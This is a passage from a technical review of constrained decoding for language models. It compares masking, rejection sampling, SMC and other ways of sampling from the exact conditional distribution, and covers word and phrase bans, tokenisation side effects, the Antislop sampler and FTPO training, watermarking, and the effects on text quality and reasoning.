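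The comparison with ASAp is less informative because the researchers stopped ASAp after 100 outputs per grammar, and it needs many more to converge. They stopped there because ASAp took about 84 minutes to write a single output on their full SQL grammar. In a separate test of speed alone, MCMC took 2.4 to 20 times as long as SHIM per valid output, and CARS took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long as SHIM to find its first valid output.

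Özgü and colleagues' divergence measure can miss the worst effects of masking because it compares the two distributions only over valid outputs that appeared among 1,000 unconstrained samples. In Park and colleagues' five-digit example, masking produces 00000 half the time, but this comparison would leave that string out because the unmodified model almost never writes it. The improvement Özgü and colleagues report is therefore in the relative odds of outputs that the model already tends to write.

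SHIM is also an approximation, and running it for longer doesn't bring it closer to p*. It gives the same estimate for any two texts with the same parser state, lexer state and next token, even if the language model would continue them very differently. If only one output in a thousand is valid, the training data will contain about one valid example.

### Which methods would work for a word ban

None of these comparisons used a fixed list of banned words. Lew and colleagues came closest by banning words of more than five letters, but they show only sample outputs and no measurements. The table lists each method's guarantee and the constraints it has been tested on.

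| Method | Does it sample from p*? | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| whole-output rejection | exactly | molecules, SQL, XML |
| CARS | exactly | molecules, SQL, XML, JSON |
| ASAp | in the limit of many outputs | program synthesis, parsing |
| MCMC | in the limit of many steps | program synthesis, parsing, XML, SQLite files |
| SMC, with or without AWRS | in the limit of many particles | code, SQL, JSON, molecules, word length |
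| DISC | asymptotically | choices from a fixed set |
| hidden Markov look-ahead with SMC | in the limit of many particles | function calls, SQL, required keywords |
| SHIM | approximately | bit-vector expressions, SQL |

Rejection sampling would work unchanged for word bans. If 95% of a model's replies already avoid the banned words, an acceptable reply takes 1.05 attempts on average. Because the check can run on the finished text, it can also catch banned words in unusual spellings, such as "paris", which the ban missed in Latitude's test.

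Rejection sampling needs many more attempts for long texts. If each paragraph has an independent 90% chance of containing no banned words, a text of ten paragraphs takes about three attempts on average and one of fifty takes about 194. Redrawing only the paragraph that failed would take about 1.1 attempts per paragraph, but the result would no longer follow p*. Openings that make a banned word likely would appear too often, because the paragraphs after them would be redrawn until they passed. Masking makes the same error with tokens instead of paragraphs.

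SMC should also carry over well. The sampler can compute α directly from the logits. For most banned words, α is close to 1 at nearly every step, so the particles' weights would stay nearly equal and the sampler would rarely need to resample.

ASAp and CARS help less here, because a banned word can appear almost anywhere. Information from one story helps only if another begins with exactly the same words, which becomes very unlikely after the first few. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) reports that when forbidden texts are common, the number ASAp must discover grows exponentially with length, and it performs much like plain rejection. A chat service also usually writes only one reply to each prompt, so it would have little chance to reuse the information.

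SHIM would need different inputs for a fixed word list, because there is no grammar to follow and at most positions the only thing to track is that no banned word has begun. The candidate token might still help, since " pasta" makes "pot" more likely later, but SHIM would lose that information as soon as it moved to the next token. A hidden Markov model could in principle retain it, and the automaton for a short word list would be tiny. It is an open question whether a few thousand hidden states are enough to predict which recipes will need a pot.

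## Does the exact conditional distribution give better text?

All the methods above aim to sample from p*, but text sampled from p* isn't necessarily better than text generated with masking. Two research groups have compared the two approaches for top-k and top-p sampling. One found that p* gave worse text, and the other called the distortion from masking a defect.

Their results are relevant to bans because truncation is a ban whose list changes at every step. Top-k with k = 50 bans everything except the 50 most likely tokens. Ordinary top-k is therefore masked sampling, and p* for the same constraint is the model's distribution over whole texts, conditioned on every token being among the 50 most likely at its step. Both groups call masked sampling local normalisation and sampling from p* global normalisation.

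### Worse text from Pythia models

In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) generated texts of up to 512 tokens, without a prompt, from four open Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. To approximate p*, they used the MCMC variant that proposes an entirely new masked text at each step, and ran 500 steps for every text they kept. They then used MAUVE to measure how similar each set of texts was to human-written web pages. The table gives the scores for the largest model, where higher is better.

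| Setting | Masked | Approximate p* |
|---|---|---|
| k = 50 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| k = 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| k = 10,000 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| top_p = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| top_p = 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| top_p = 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| no truncation | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Without truncation the two distributions are identical, so the gap in the last row is due to chance. Most of the other gaps are much larger. The texts from p* also shared more wording with one another. Their self-BLEU, which measures this overlap, was 0.033 at k = 50, compared with 0.0018 for masked texts.

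The published samples help explain the low scores. With k = 50, one text generated by masking was a news report about Hurricane Dorian, while the text from p* was the start of a C header file. With k = 100, masking produced a post about politics and p* produced a software licence notice.

Licence notices are very predictable, so they rarely contain a token outside the top 50. Suppose that at every step the top 50 tokens hold 99.9% of the probability in a licence notice, but only 90% in a news story. The unmodified model then has a 90% chance of staying within the top 50 for 100 tokens of the licence, and a 0.003% chance for the news story. Compared with masking, p* therefore raises the odds of the licence over the news story by a factor of about 34,000. It preserves the odds among permitted texts, but most of the texts that satisfy this constraint are boilerplate.

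Repetitive text is also relatively more common under p* than under masking, for the same reason. Once a model is stuck in a loop, the next token is nearly certain, so the allowed mass is close to 1 and masking raises the loop's probability by less than that of other texts.

Gareev and colleagues found that the scores changed little after about 100 MCMC steps. This is only weak evidence of convergence, because a chain will also stop changing once it reaches a text with a very large weight. The true p* may favour predictable text even more than their samples do.

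### How large the distortion is

Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, measured how much local normalisation changes the odds between two texts. For each setting, they had Llama 2 7B generate 1,000 pairs of 100-token continuations of the word "The". They then compared each pair's odds under local and global normalisation. The unknown constant in p* cancels in this comparison, so they didn't need to sample from p*.

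They included temperature, which also has a global version. The global version raises the probability of the whole text to a power and rescales once, instead of doing this for each token.

The table gives the median factor by which local normalisation changed the odds. The researchers chose the settings in each row to rescale by about the same amount on average.

| Top-k | Temperature | Top_p |
|---|---|---|
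| k = 5: 18,000 | 0.86: 390 | 0.65: 98 |
| k = 50: 26 | 0.95: 10 | 0.88: 2.6 |
| k = 150: 6.6 | 0.98: 2.6 | 0.95: 1.4 |

Top-p distorts the odds least because it keeps roughly the same share of the probability at each step. If it always kept exactly 88%, all 100-token texts would have the same product of allowed masses, and the odds between them would not change. In practice the share varies, since a single token with a probability of 0.99 exceeds the target, but the share that top-k keeps varies much more.

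A word ban differs from both because its allowed mass is close to 1 at most steps and drops sharply where the banned word is likely. The figures in the table therefore don't apply to word bans. Kempton and Burrell also expect less distortion in models that are more certain about the next token.

### A trace in the finished text

The distortion is large enough to help identify machine-written text. *TempTest* (Kempton, Burrell and Cheverall, 2025) presents a detector that computes a text's log-probability under plain sampling and under sampling at a given temperature, then divides the difference by the number of tokens. This score is the text's log importance weight per token, with temperature in place of a ban. A low score suggests that the text came from sampling at that temperature.

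On 50-token passages, with the generating model and temperature known, TempTest reached an average AUROC of 0.945. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human one, so guessing would give 0.5. Using the text's likelihood alone gave 0.813, so including the rescaling factors helped considerably. The best competing detector, Fast-DetectGPT, reached 0.936. When a different model scored the text, TempTest fell to 0.815 and Fast-DetectGPT to 0.809.

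A second test is closer to a ban. Kempton and colleagues searched 500 human-written stories for passages of at least 30 tokens in which every token was in Llama 3.1's top 50, and found such passages in 61 stories. They then had the model write replacements of the same length with top-50 sampling, so every token in both sets was permitted. A detector that used only the average allowed mass distinguished the human passages from the model's with an AUROC of 0.695.

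This works because human writers don't restrict themselves to the top 50 tokens. They stay within the top 50 for 30 tokens only by chance, most likely where the top 50 hold nearly all the probability, whereas top-50 sampling stays within them everywhere. Selecting these human passages is in effect rejection sampling, while the machine passages come from masking.

Someone who knew the model and the banned words could use the same calculation to look for a word ban. Kempton and colleagues didn't test word bans, and the signal was already too weak for them to report results for top_p.

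That a detector can find the distortion doesn't mean that readers would mind it.

### Likelihood and entropy as measures of quality

Kempton and Burrell also measured quality by average log-likelihood (how probable the text is under the unmodified model) and diversity by entropy. They generated 30 texts of 15 tokens at each of many settings. At any given entropy, texts from p* tended to have a higher likelihood than texts generated by masking.

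The mathematics nearly guarantees this result. Entropy plus average log-likelihood equals minus the KL divergence from p, and p* is the permitted distribution with the smallest divergence. The two-opening example, with stories grouped by opening, gives these values in nats:

| | Entropy | Average log-likelihood | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| masking | 0.69 | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| p* | 0.33 | −1.02 | −0.69 |

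Here p* has the higher sum but the lower entropy. Gareev and colleagues also found p* less diverse at the same k, so p* needs a larger k to match the entropy of masked text. A larger k permits more texts and can only raise the sum for p*. At equal entropy, p* must therefore have the higher likelihood. The two groups' findings on diversity are compatible because one group compares the methods at the same k and the other at the same entropy.

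None of this shows that the stories are better. In the example, p* scores higher because it mostly picks the opening "It was a", which doesn't affect how good the story is. A licence notice also has a high likelihood. Kempton and Burrell acknowledge that their measures of quality and diversity are imperfect. By their definitions, a model that always tells the same good joke has high quality, and one that produces different nonsense each time has high diversity.

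MAUVE is also limited because a low score can mean either that the texts don't look human or that they don't cover the variety of human writing. Neither group asked people to judge the texts.

Tasks with checkable answers also test whether more likely text is better. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) used MCMC to approximate the global version of temperature and compared it with ordinary low temperature on three models. The global version scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 74.8% with the global version and 69.0% with ordinary low temperature.

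Later results are less favourable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested the same method with Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, both the global method and standard sampling got 10.0% right. Across the AIME problems, the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

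Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, compared eight sampling methods on six benchmarks, and none reliably beat ordinary low-temperature sampling. Across repeated answers to the same question, the correlation between likelihood and correctness averaged about zero on every benchmark except MATH500. Likelihood is therefore a poor guide for choosing between a masked text and one from p*.

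### Why p* favours short answers

The texts that Gareev and colleagues sampled from p* were shorter than the masked ones, by a factor of nearly four at some settings. Kempton and Burrell, who kept length constant, suspect that this difference is the main reason for the poor MAUVE scores, but they didn't repeat the MAUVE comparison at equal lengths to test this. Length probably isn't the whole explanation, since a licence notice also has an advantage over a news story of the same length.

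The longer the answer, the less likely the unmodified model is to avoid a banned token. If the token has a 1% chance at every step, the model completes a 100-token answer without it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For a 1,000-token answer, the probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

Suppose the model writes a million answers, half of them short and half long. About 183,000 of the short ones are clean, but only about 22 of the long ones are. Discarding the rest preserves the relative odds of any two clean answers, but makes long answers about 8,500 times rarer than short ones. With masking, half the answers would still be long.

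The table shows how quickly the effect shrinks when the banned token is rarer.

| Chance per token | 100 tokens survive | 1,000 tokens survive | Advantage of the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 8,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 2.5 |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.1 |

Banning a single uncommon word therefore gives nearly the same answer lengths under both targets. Banning a common word, or a long list of stock phrases, could make long answers very rare under p*.

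The exact conditional distribution, p*, could also favour unhelpful answers. Suppose a model answers a question in 500 tokens 99% of the time and otherwise replies in one sentence that it can't help. If the banned token has a 1% chance at each step of the long answer and never appears in the short reply, the short reply has a 61% probability under p*.

A global target doesn't always shorten text in practice. In Karan and Du's test on MATH500, responses averaged 679 tokens with their sampler, compared with 600 under standard sampling. Their sampler takes only ten MCMC steps for each block of 192 tokens, so it may not have got close enough to its target to show the target's bias towards short texts.

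### What each target preserves

Topics change for the same reason as lengths. With the ban on "pot", if the model chooses pasta or salad with equal probability, and would use "pot" in 95% of its pasta recipes and 2% of its salad recipes, only about 5% of the recipes from p* are for pasta.

Masking still gives pasta half the time, but the recipe may begin "Fill a large" before the sampler has to avoid "pot", and the sentence may become awkward if there is no natural alternative. Masking therefore preserves the early choices of topic and length but can strain the wording later. Sampling from p* changes how often each topic and length appears, while keeping the odds between permitted outputs the same.

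The main argument for p* is that only conditioning preserves the relative probabilities of all outputs that satisfy the constraint, as Lipkin and colleagues point out. This matters when researchers are studying the model's probabilities, and when a grammar allows an early choice to rule out a good ending.

For someone who merely dislikes a word, masking is usually the better target. Sampling from p* produces what the model writes when it happens not to use the word, which may be about something else. The user presumably wants the same recipe, worded from the start so that it doesn't need "pot", but neither target is designed to produce that.

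### Compromises

One compromise is to draw a length from the unmodified model's usual range first, then sample from p* among texts of that length. In the example with a million answers, half would still be long.

Doing this exactly is hard. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that computing the normalising constant is #P-hard even when the only constraint is that the text ends at a given length. Rejection sampling with a range of lengths avoids this calculation, but if each token has a 1% chance of being banned, it would take about 23,000 attempts to get one clean text of 1,000 tokens. Fixing the length also doesn't stop the topic from shifting, because a long salad recipe is still more likely to be clean than a long pasta recipe.

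Kempton and Burrell mention a theoretical alternative that normalises as though the text never ended. The probabilities at each step then don't depend on how much text remains, but calculating them would require the largest eigenvalue of a very large matrix.

A second compromise is to look ahead only a few tokens. The sampler would multiply each allowed token's probability by the chance that the m tokens after it contain nothing banned, and then rescale. With m = 0 this is ordinary masking, and as m grows it approaches p*.

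A window of ten tokens would make "Fill a large" less likely, because "pot" often comes next. It would hardly affect the choice between pasta and salad if "pot" usually appears much later. It would also make Latitude's " par" less likely, because the model was likely to complete it as "paris" immediately.

Looking ahead would have a small effect on length. In the earlier example, texts average 99 tokens under masking, 90 when looking ten tokens ahead, and 50 under p*.

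Estimating the survival chance for every candidate token would be slow. A faster approximation is to redraw any block of ten tokens that contains a banned one, like the redrawn paragraphs described earlier. But if one block ends with "Fill a large", redrawing the next block can't change those words.

A sampler might not need to look ahead at every token. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the global version of temperature differs from the unmodified model mainly at a few clusters of uncertain tokens, so their sampler does most of its redrawing there. If bans behave similarly, a sampler could look ahead only where a banned word is likely to come up soon and use ordinary masking elsewhere.

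## What happens to writing when words are banned?

People who ban tokens usually want to block a particular word, but words don't match tokens one to one. The ban may block words that nobody objected to and still let the unwanted word through in another form. This mismatch causes much of the damage that bans do to writing.

### Banning too much and too little

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a tokeniser may split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" removes "catatonic" and every other word that begins with that token. vLLM's method blocks only a word's last token, which leaves the other words available, but by then the model has already written "cat" and has to continue from it.

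Common words have the opposite problem, because each has several tokens. OpenAI banned only one token to remove "pot", which probably left "Pot" and "pots" available. When Latitude ran its tests, OpenAI's interface accepted biases for at most 300 tokens, enough for about 100 words with three forms each.

Even if every form of a word is banned, a model can still build the word from smaller tokens. *Most Language Models can be Poets too* (2023) reports that models occasionally write a word in pieces even when the vocabulary contains it whole. Banning the pieces too would make rare words hard to write, because they have no token of their own.

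A ban on a letter avoids this problem because the software can remove every token that contains the letter, and no combination of the remaining tokens can produce it. But the model can still get around the ban in other ways. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* tested Mistral-7B on short writing tasks with one vowel forbidden, and lists as workarounds answering in a foreign language, adding needless accents and using Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones.

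In languages with many word endings, a model can also switch to another form of the same word. *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (Jon, Variš and colleagues, 2023) studied this in translation from English to Czech. The researchers translated each sentence once, banned all the content words in that translation, and translated the sentence again. Even under the strictest ban, 7% to 9% of the banned words still appeared if capitalisation is ignored, presumably because the model capitalised them differently or split them into different tokens.

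Quality fell sharply, as one would expect when every important word is banned. The score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, dropped from 0.60 to 0.06 when the software blocked only complete banned words, and to −0.34 when it blocked every piece of those words wherever the piece appeared.

Jon and colleagues then banned only the words that a human translator hadn't used. The COMET score fell only to 0.58 with whole-word bans, and to 0.48 with bans on word pieces. Banning a word therefore lowers translation quality only a little when a good alternative exists, but banning its pieces still lowers it more. They also trained a model on lists of banned word stems, to discourage it from using the same word with another ending. This reduced the evasion, though many cases remained.

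### The same word in other pieces

A tokeniser converts each text into one sequence of tokens. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this sequence canonical. The same vocabulary usually allows many other sequences that spell the same text, and even "Hello, world" has hundreds. Training data contains only canonical sequences, but softmax gives the others some probability too.

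*Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) reports that most of the probability given to non-canonical token sequences goes to ones that are almost canonical, such as those with a single token split in two. Splitting a token is also the easiest way around a word ban. Suppose a model gives the banned token a probability of 0.9 and the first half of the same word 0.001. Renormalising raises the first half to 0.01, and once the model has written that half, the second may be very likely.

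Models also write non-canonical sequences when nothing is banned. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, found them in 5% to 29% of German outputs from two open models, depending on the model and task. In longer translations by GPT-4o mini, when a word first appeared in unusual pieces, every later occurrence used the same pieces in 88% of cases. If a respelling gets past a ban once, the model may therefore keep using it.

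In two studies, models performed worse when given these unfamiliar sequences. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, split the words of prompts at random and ran three chat models on 20 benchmarks that were almost entirely in English. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B 88% and OLMo-2-7B 73%. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the test in 27 languages and found average losses of 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. Losses were larger in languages whose words normally take more tokens.

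In both studies the odd tokens were in the prompt, whereas a ban puts them in the model's own answer, and there is some reason to think this is worse. When Zheng and colleagues split prompts into single characters, base models (which have had no chat training) replied with text such as "I aam glade tio hear". The base version of Llama-3.1-8B could still repeat oddly split words correctly 91% of the time. But it did no better than chance at telling oddly split words from real misspellings, and neither did the chat version. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both versions treat odd splits as typing errors, which base models imitate and chat models ignore.

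Chat models seem to ignore the errors because the errors are in someone else's turn. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model on instructions and answers, with and without the markers that separate the two. In reply to character-level prompts, 79% of the words it wrote were common English words when it was trained with the markers, compared with 7% without them. No marker separates a respelled word in the model's own answer from the text that follows, so the model may well imitate the respelling. None of these experiments tested that case directly.

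One remedy is a second ban, on every token that would make the sequence non-canonical. Chatzi and colleagues prove that, with the three most common types of tokeniser, a sequence that becomes non-canonical stays non-canonical whatever follows, so the software can check each token as it comes. In their German tests, this ban lowered an automatic translation score from 0.72 to 0.70 for Llama and from 0.73 to 0.71 for Qwen, within the margin of error. Combined with a word ban, it would stop " Paris" from returning in two pieces, but not " paris", whose canonical form in GPT-3 already has two pieces.

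Vieira and colleagues used the same ban to compare masked sampling with the exact conditional distribution, p*. They measured how well each predicted real text, in bits, where fewer is better. p* did better with all six models on news articles from the Penn Treebank, but masking did better with five of the six on Wikipedia articles. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, masking reduced the average from 248.2 bits per text to 245.8, and p* reduced it to 246.8.

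### Overused phrases and the Antislop sampler

Paech and colleagues wanted to remove the stock phrases, often called slop, that make machine-written fiction easy to recognise. They had each model write 2,000 stories and compared its word frequencies with those of human writing. In stories by gemma-3-12b, an open model from Google, the name "Elara" was about 85,000 times as common as in human text. "Flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 66 of 67 models.

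The ban lists built from these comparisons contain up to 8,000 patterns. According to the published settings, the 2,000-pattern list has 1,000 single words, 500 two-word combinations and 500 three-word combinations, such as "voice barely whisper", with small words like "above" and "a" left out.

The sampler lets the model write freely, checks the text for banned patterns as it grows, and backtracks when one appears. It returns to the pattern's first token, lowers that token's probability at that position and draws again. The token keeps its normal probability everywhere else in the story.

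An example shows how backtracking differs from the other methods. Suppose the model writes "voice" next with probability 0.5, and 40% of the time it would go on to write "voice barely above a whisper". The table gives the probability that "voice" is still the next word under each method when the phrase is banned outright.

| Method | Chance of "voice" |
|---|---|
| ban on the first token | 0 |
| backtracking | 0.30 |
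| exact conditional distribution for this phrase | 0.375 |
| ban on the last token | 0.50 |

Backtracking keeps "voice" only if the first attempt doesn't lead to the phrase, so the probability of "voice" is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The exact method would discard the failed attempt and draw again with "voice" still available, giving 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375, so backtracking uses the word slightly too rarely. Banning the last token leaves the chance of "voice" at 0.5, but may force the model to finish "voice barely above a" with something worse.

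### How the methods compared

The main test applied each method to gemma-3-12b with lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns, and the model wrote 1,000 stories per condition. GPT-5 then scored the stories out of 100 for spelling, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality.

The unmodified model's stories scored 67.8 on average. Banning tokens for 8,000 patterns, with a bias of −100, reduced the average to 28. Paech and colleagues describe the resulting text as repetitive, misspelled and incoherent, and consider the method unusable even at 2,000 patterns. Their own sampler removed every banned pattern, and its stories scored slightly higher than the unmodified model's.

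The collapse under token banning seems to come mostly from how crudely it forbids patterns, since forbidding 8,000 of them didn't in itself make the writing worse. Paech and colleagues describe token banning as blocking the first token of each pattern at every position. To prevent "voice barely above a whisper", it removes "voice" from the whole story. With thousands of patterns banned, the model loses the beginnings of many ordinary words and has to build them from unusual pieces, which could explain the misspellings.

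The test gives little evidence about more careful bans. Banning 20 single-token words would block almost nothing else, and banning last tokens, as vLLM does, would leave "voice" available. Paech and colleagues tested neither. Their quality scores come from a language model, and they call for human raters to repeat the comparison. A smaller test on 96 prompts from another source gave similar results.

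Backtracking is slow because the sampler discards text and writes it again, sometimes hundreds of times per story. On an H100 graphics card, backtracking cut throughput by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues regard these as worst cases, since few users need such long lists. Their faster version also loses time because it writes text in chunks and checks each chunk only when it is complete. Building the check into the server software would save some time.

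### Soft bans

Sometimes a banned word is needed, as when a user who has banned "tapestry" asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. The sampler therefore has an adjustable strength s between 0 and 1. It multiplies the probability of the banned pattern's first token by 10^(−10s), then applies min-p to remove the least likely candidates. If the sampler draws the same token again, it keeps it.

In the paper's example, the model has written "The art of" and gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and "Mural", the next most likely token, 0.0005. A penalty of strength 0.2 lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" is still a twentieth as likely, below the min-p threshold of a tenth, so the model still writes "Tapestry". At a strength of 0.4, "Tapestry" falls to 0.0001 and "Mural" becomes about five times as likely. If these are the only two candidates left, the model writes "Mural" about 83% of the time.

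Paech and colleagues tested the sampler by asking for stories that use a banned phrase exactly three times. At a ban strength of 0.4, it allowed the phrase in these stories and still removed about 90% of banned patterns from ordinary ones. An absolute ban would block the phrase even when the prompt asks for it.

The sampler can also ban sentence patterns with no fixed wording. Paech and colleagues wrote search expressions for the construction "it's not X, it's Y", which some models use more than six times as often as people do. When the sampler used these expressions, the small model qwen3-4b stopped producing the construction altogether. A list of banned tokens could not do this, because every word in the construction is common.

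### Training the phrases out

Because the sampler is slow, Paech and colleagues also tried training the model to avoid the phrases without it. Each time the sampler backtracks, it produces a training example containing the story so far, the rejected first token of the phrase and several acceptable alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for instance, the rejected token is "Elara" and the alternatives include "Nadia" and "Freya".

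They compared two training methods on these examples. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method, raises the probability of one preferred answer relative to a rejected one. Their own method, final token preference optimisation (FTPO), raises the probability of several alternatives at once and is designed to limit changes to the rest of the vocabulary.

For each alternative, FTPO looks at the gap Δ between its logit and that of the rejected token. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

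log(1 + exp(m − Δ))

where m is the margin by which the alternative should win. A weight on this loss shrinks as the gap grows and reaches zero at Δ = m, so training stops pushing once the alternative is far enough ahead. FTPO also penalises the squared change in every other logit. The rejected token and its alternatives can move a certain distance freely before a similar penalty applies to them.

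The table gives the results for gemma-3-12b. "Long stories" is a separate score for stories of about 30,000 tokens, judged by Claude Sonnet 4. "Variety" measures the range of vocabulary, with the original model at 100.

| Training and list size | Quality | Long stories | Variety | Patterns removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 0% |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 | 92% |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 | 90% |
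| FTPO, 8,000 | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 83% |
| DPO, 2,000 | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 | 82% |
| DPO, 4,000 | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 | 81% |
| DPO, 8,000 | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 81% |

FTPO's limits on how far the logits can move appear to explain much of its advantage. Raising the margin so high that training never stopped moving the logits lowered quality to 19.6 and made the model repeat single words. Removing the penalty on moving the logits of the rejected token and its alternatives lowered quality to 39.7. FTPO doesn't work equally well on every model. Llama-3.3-70B was more easily damaged, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer, which removed just 66% of the patterns.

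### Can readers still understand the text?

A story can do without "flickered", but a description may depend on the very words that a ban removes. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, tested this with Taboo, a party game in which players describe a target word without using five related words printed on a card. They used 194 Italian cards and two open-weight models, Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b, and limited each description to 30 words. They compared four ways to enforce the rules:

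- A prompt listed the forbidden words and told the model to avoid them and any word with the same root.
- A static ban removed, before the model began, every token that shared a beginning with a forbidden word's stem.
- Backtracking checked each finished word and, if it was forbidden, returned to its first token and blocked that token there.
- Steering changed the model's internal activations to push them away from the forbidden concepts. They tried this only with Gemma.

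The table shows the percentage of descriptions that used neither a forbidden word, nor a related form, nor the target word itself.

| Model | No rule | Prompt | Static ban | Backtracking | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0 | 91.2 | 98.5 | 96.4 | 55.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | 24.7 | 72.2 | 82.5 | 82.0 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | 34.0 | 97.4 | 92.3 | 87.1 | – |

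Under both kinds of ban, most of the remaining failures were descriptions that contained the target word. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b included it in 17.5% of descriptions under either ban, compared with 3.1% when prompted. With reasoning, the figures were 7.7% for the static ban, 12.4% for backtracking and 2.1% for the prompt. The target word wasn't on the ban list, and Candussio and colleagues deliberately didn't tell the models to avoid it. Once the related words were banned, it may often have been the most likely word left. The prompt's list of forbidden words may also have made it clearer that naming the target word would spoil the game.

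Candussio and colleagues then measured how easy the descriptions were to guess. With Gemma as both writer and guesser, the target was among the ten most likely guesses for 11.3% of prompted descriptions, 17.5% under the static ban, 17.0% under backtracking and 21.1% under steering. With no rule, the figure was 24.7%. When gpt-oss-20b guessed from the same descriptions, those written under the bans were again easier to guess than the prompted ones.

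Human guessers also did best with the bans, getting 38% right, compared with 31% for steering and 23% for the prompt. Candussio and colleagues suggest that prompting makes the model overcautious and vague, whereas a ban pushes it towards a more precise paraphrase. But the percentages imply only 24 correct guesses out of 63 for the bans and 15 out of 64 for the prompt, a difference of less than two standard errors. Some of the advantage may also come from descriptions that gave away the answer. When people wrote the descriptions, other people guessed 85% to 95% of the words.

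Some of the failures are fluent. Under a ban, Gemma described *semolino* (semolina) as a small drop of liquid, often salty, like a tear or light rain. That description would have passed a check for fluency or for banned words. About 6% of the descriptions written under a ban switched to another language, compared with 45% of the steered ones. The prompted ones stayed in Italian.

The static ban was often far too broad. One card forbids "per la miseria", an Italian exclamation, and the software treated "per" (for) and "la" (the) as forbidden words. The ban for that card removed 2,171 tokens, including pieces of unrelated words such as *larghezza* (width). Yet Gemma's descriptions were almost equally guessable with static bans and with backtracking. The static ban removed an average of 469 of Gemma's 262,145 tokens per card, and the descriptions were very short. A crude ban may do little harm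 under those conditions, even though it ruined the stories in Paech and colleagues' test.

### Why predictable text suffers most

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method for marking machine-written text by banning half the vocabulary at every step. The previous token seeds a random number generator that divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the software bans every red token. Anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists and count the red tokens in a text. Human writers pick red tokens about half the time, while the marked text contains none.

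When many next words would work, banning a random half of them hardly matters. If the probability is spread evenly over thousands of tokens, the allowed mass α is always about 0.5. The ban then shifts the distribution by 0.69 nats per token but barely changes the odds between whole texts.

Bans damage predictable text much more than open-ended text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which "Obama" almost always follows. Suppose "Obama" has a probability of 0.99 and the green and red lists split the remaining 0.01 equally. If "Obama" is green, α is 0.995 and the ban changes almost nothing. If it is red, α is 0.005 and the model has to write a token that had a very low probability before the ban. The average of −ln α over the two cases is 2.65 nats, nearly four times the open-ended figure. Computer code and famous quotations have the same problem, since often only one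 token is right.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary word bans. A writer can replace "suddenly" in most sentences, but not a word in a name or a quotation.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore preferred a softer version, which adds a fixed bias to the scores of green tokens. With a bias of 2, "Obama" keeps a probability of 0.96 even when it is red, while about 88% of tokens in open-ended text are green. The watermark therefore appears mostly where the model has several plausible tokens to choose from.

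Later watermarks avoid changing the probabilities at all. In a 2022 lecture, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a scheme that uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to give each token i a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the largest value of

rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

Averaged over all possible keys, this picks each token with exactly its original probability pᵢ, so "Obama" still follows "Barack" 99% of the time. The chosen tokens tend to have high values of rᵢ, which someone with the key can detect. Chatzi and colleagues use an equivalent calculation to ban non-canonical tokens. They skip the forbidden tokens and so sample from the renormalised distribution.

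*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which also has a version that preserves each token's probability on average. In a live test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally. A watermark can preserve these average probabilities because any token can carry its signal, whereas a word ban has to remove a particular word however likely it is.

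## What happens to correctness and reasoning?

A ban can lower a model's accuracy in two ways. It can distort the choice among permitted answers by steering the text onto a path where wrong answers are more likely. It can also stop the model from working through the problem before answering. Sampling from p* might fix the first problem, but it can't fix the second.

Reddy and colleagues' algebra example isolates the effect of having no room for working. The model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 without writing any steps, and it favours 27, the value of 2x − 1 found in the first step, over the correct answer, 14.

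### Writing a draft first

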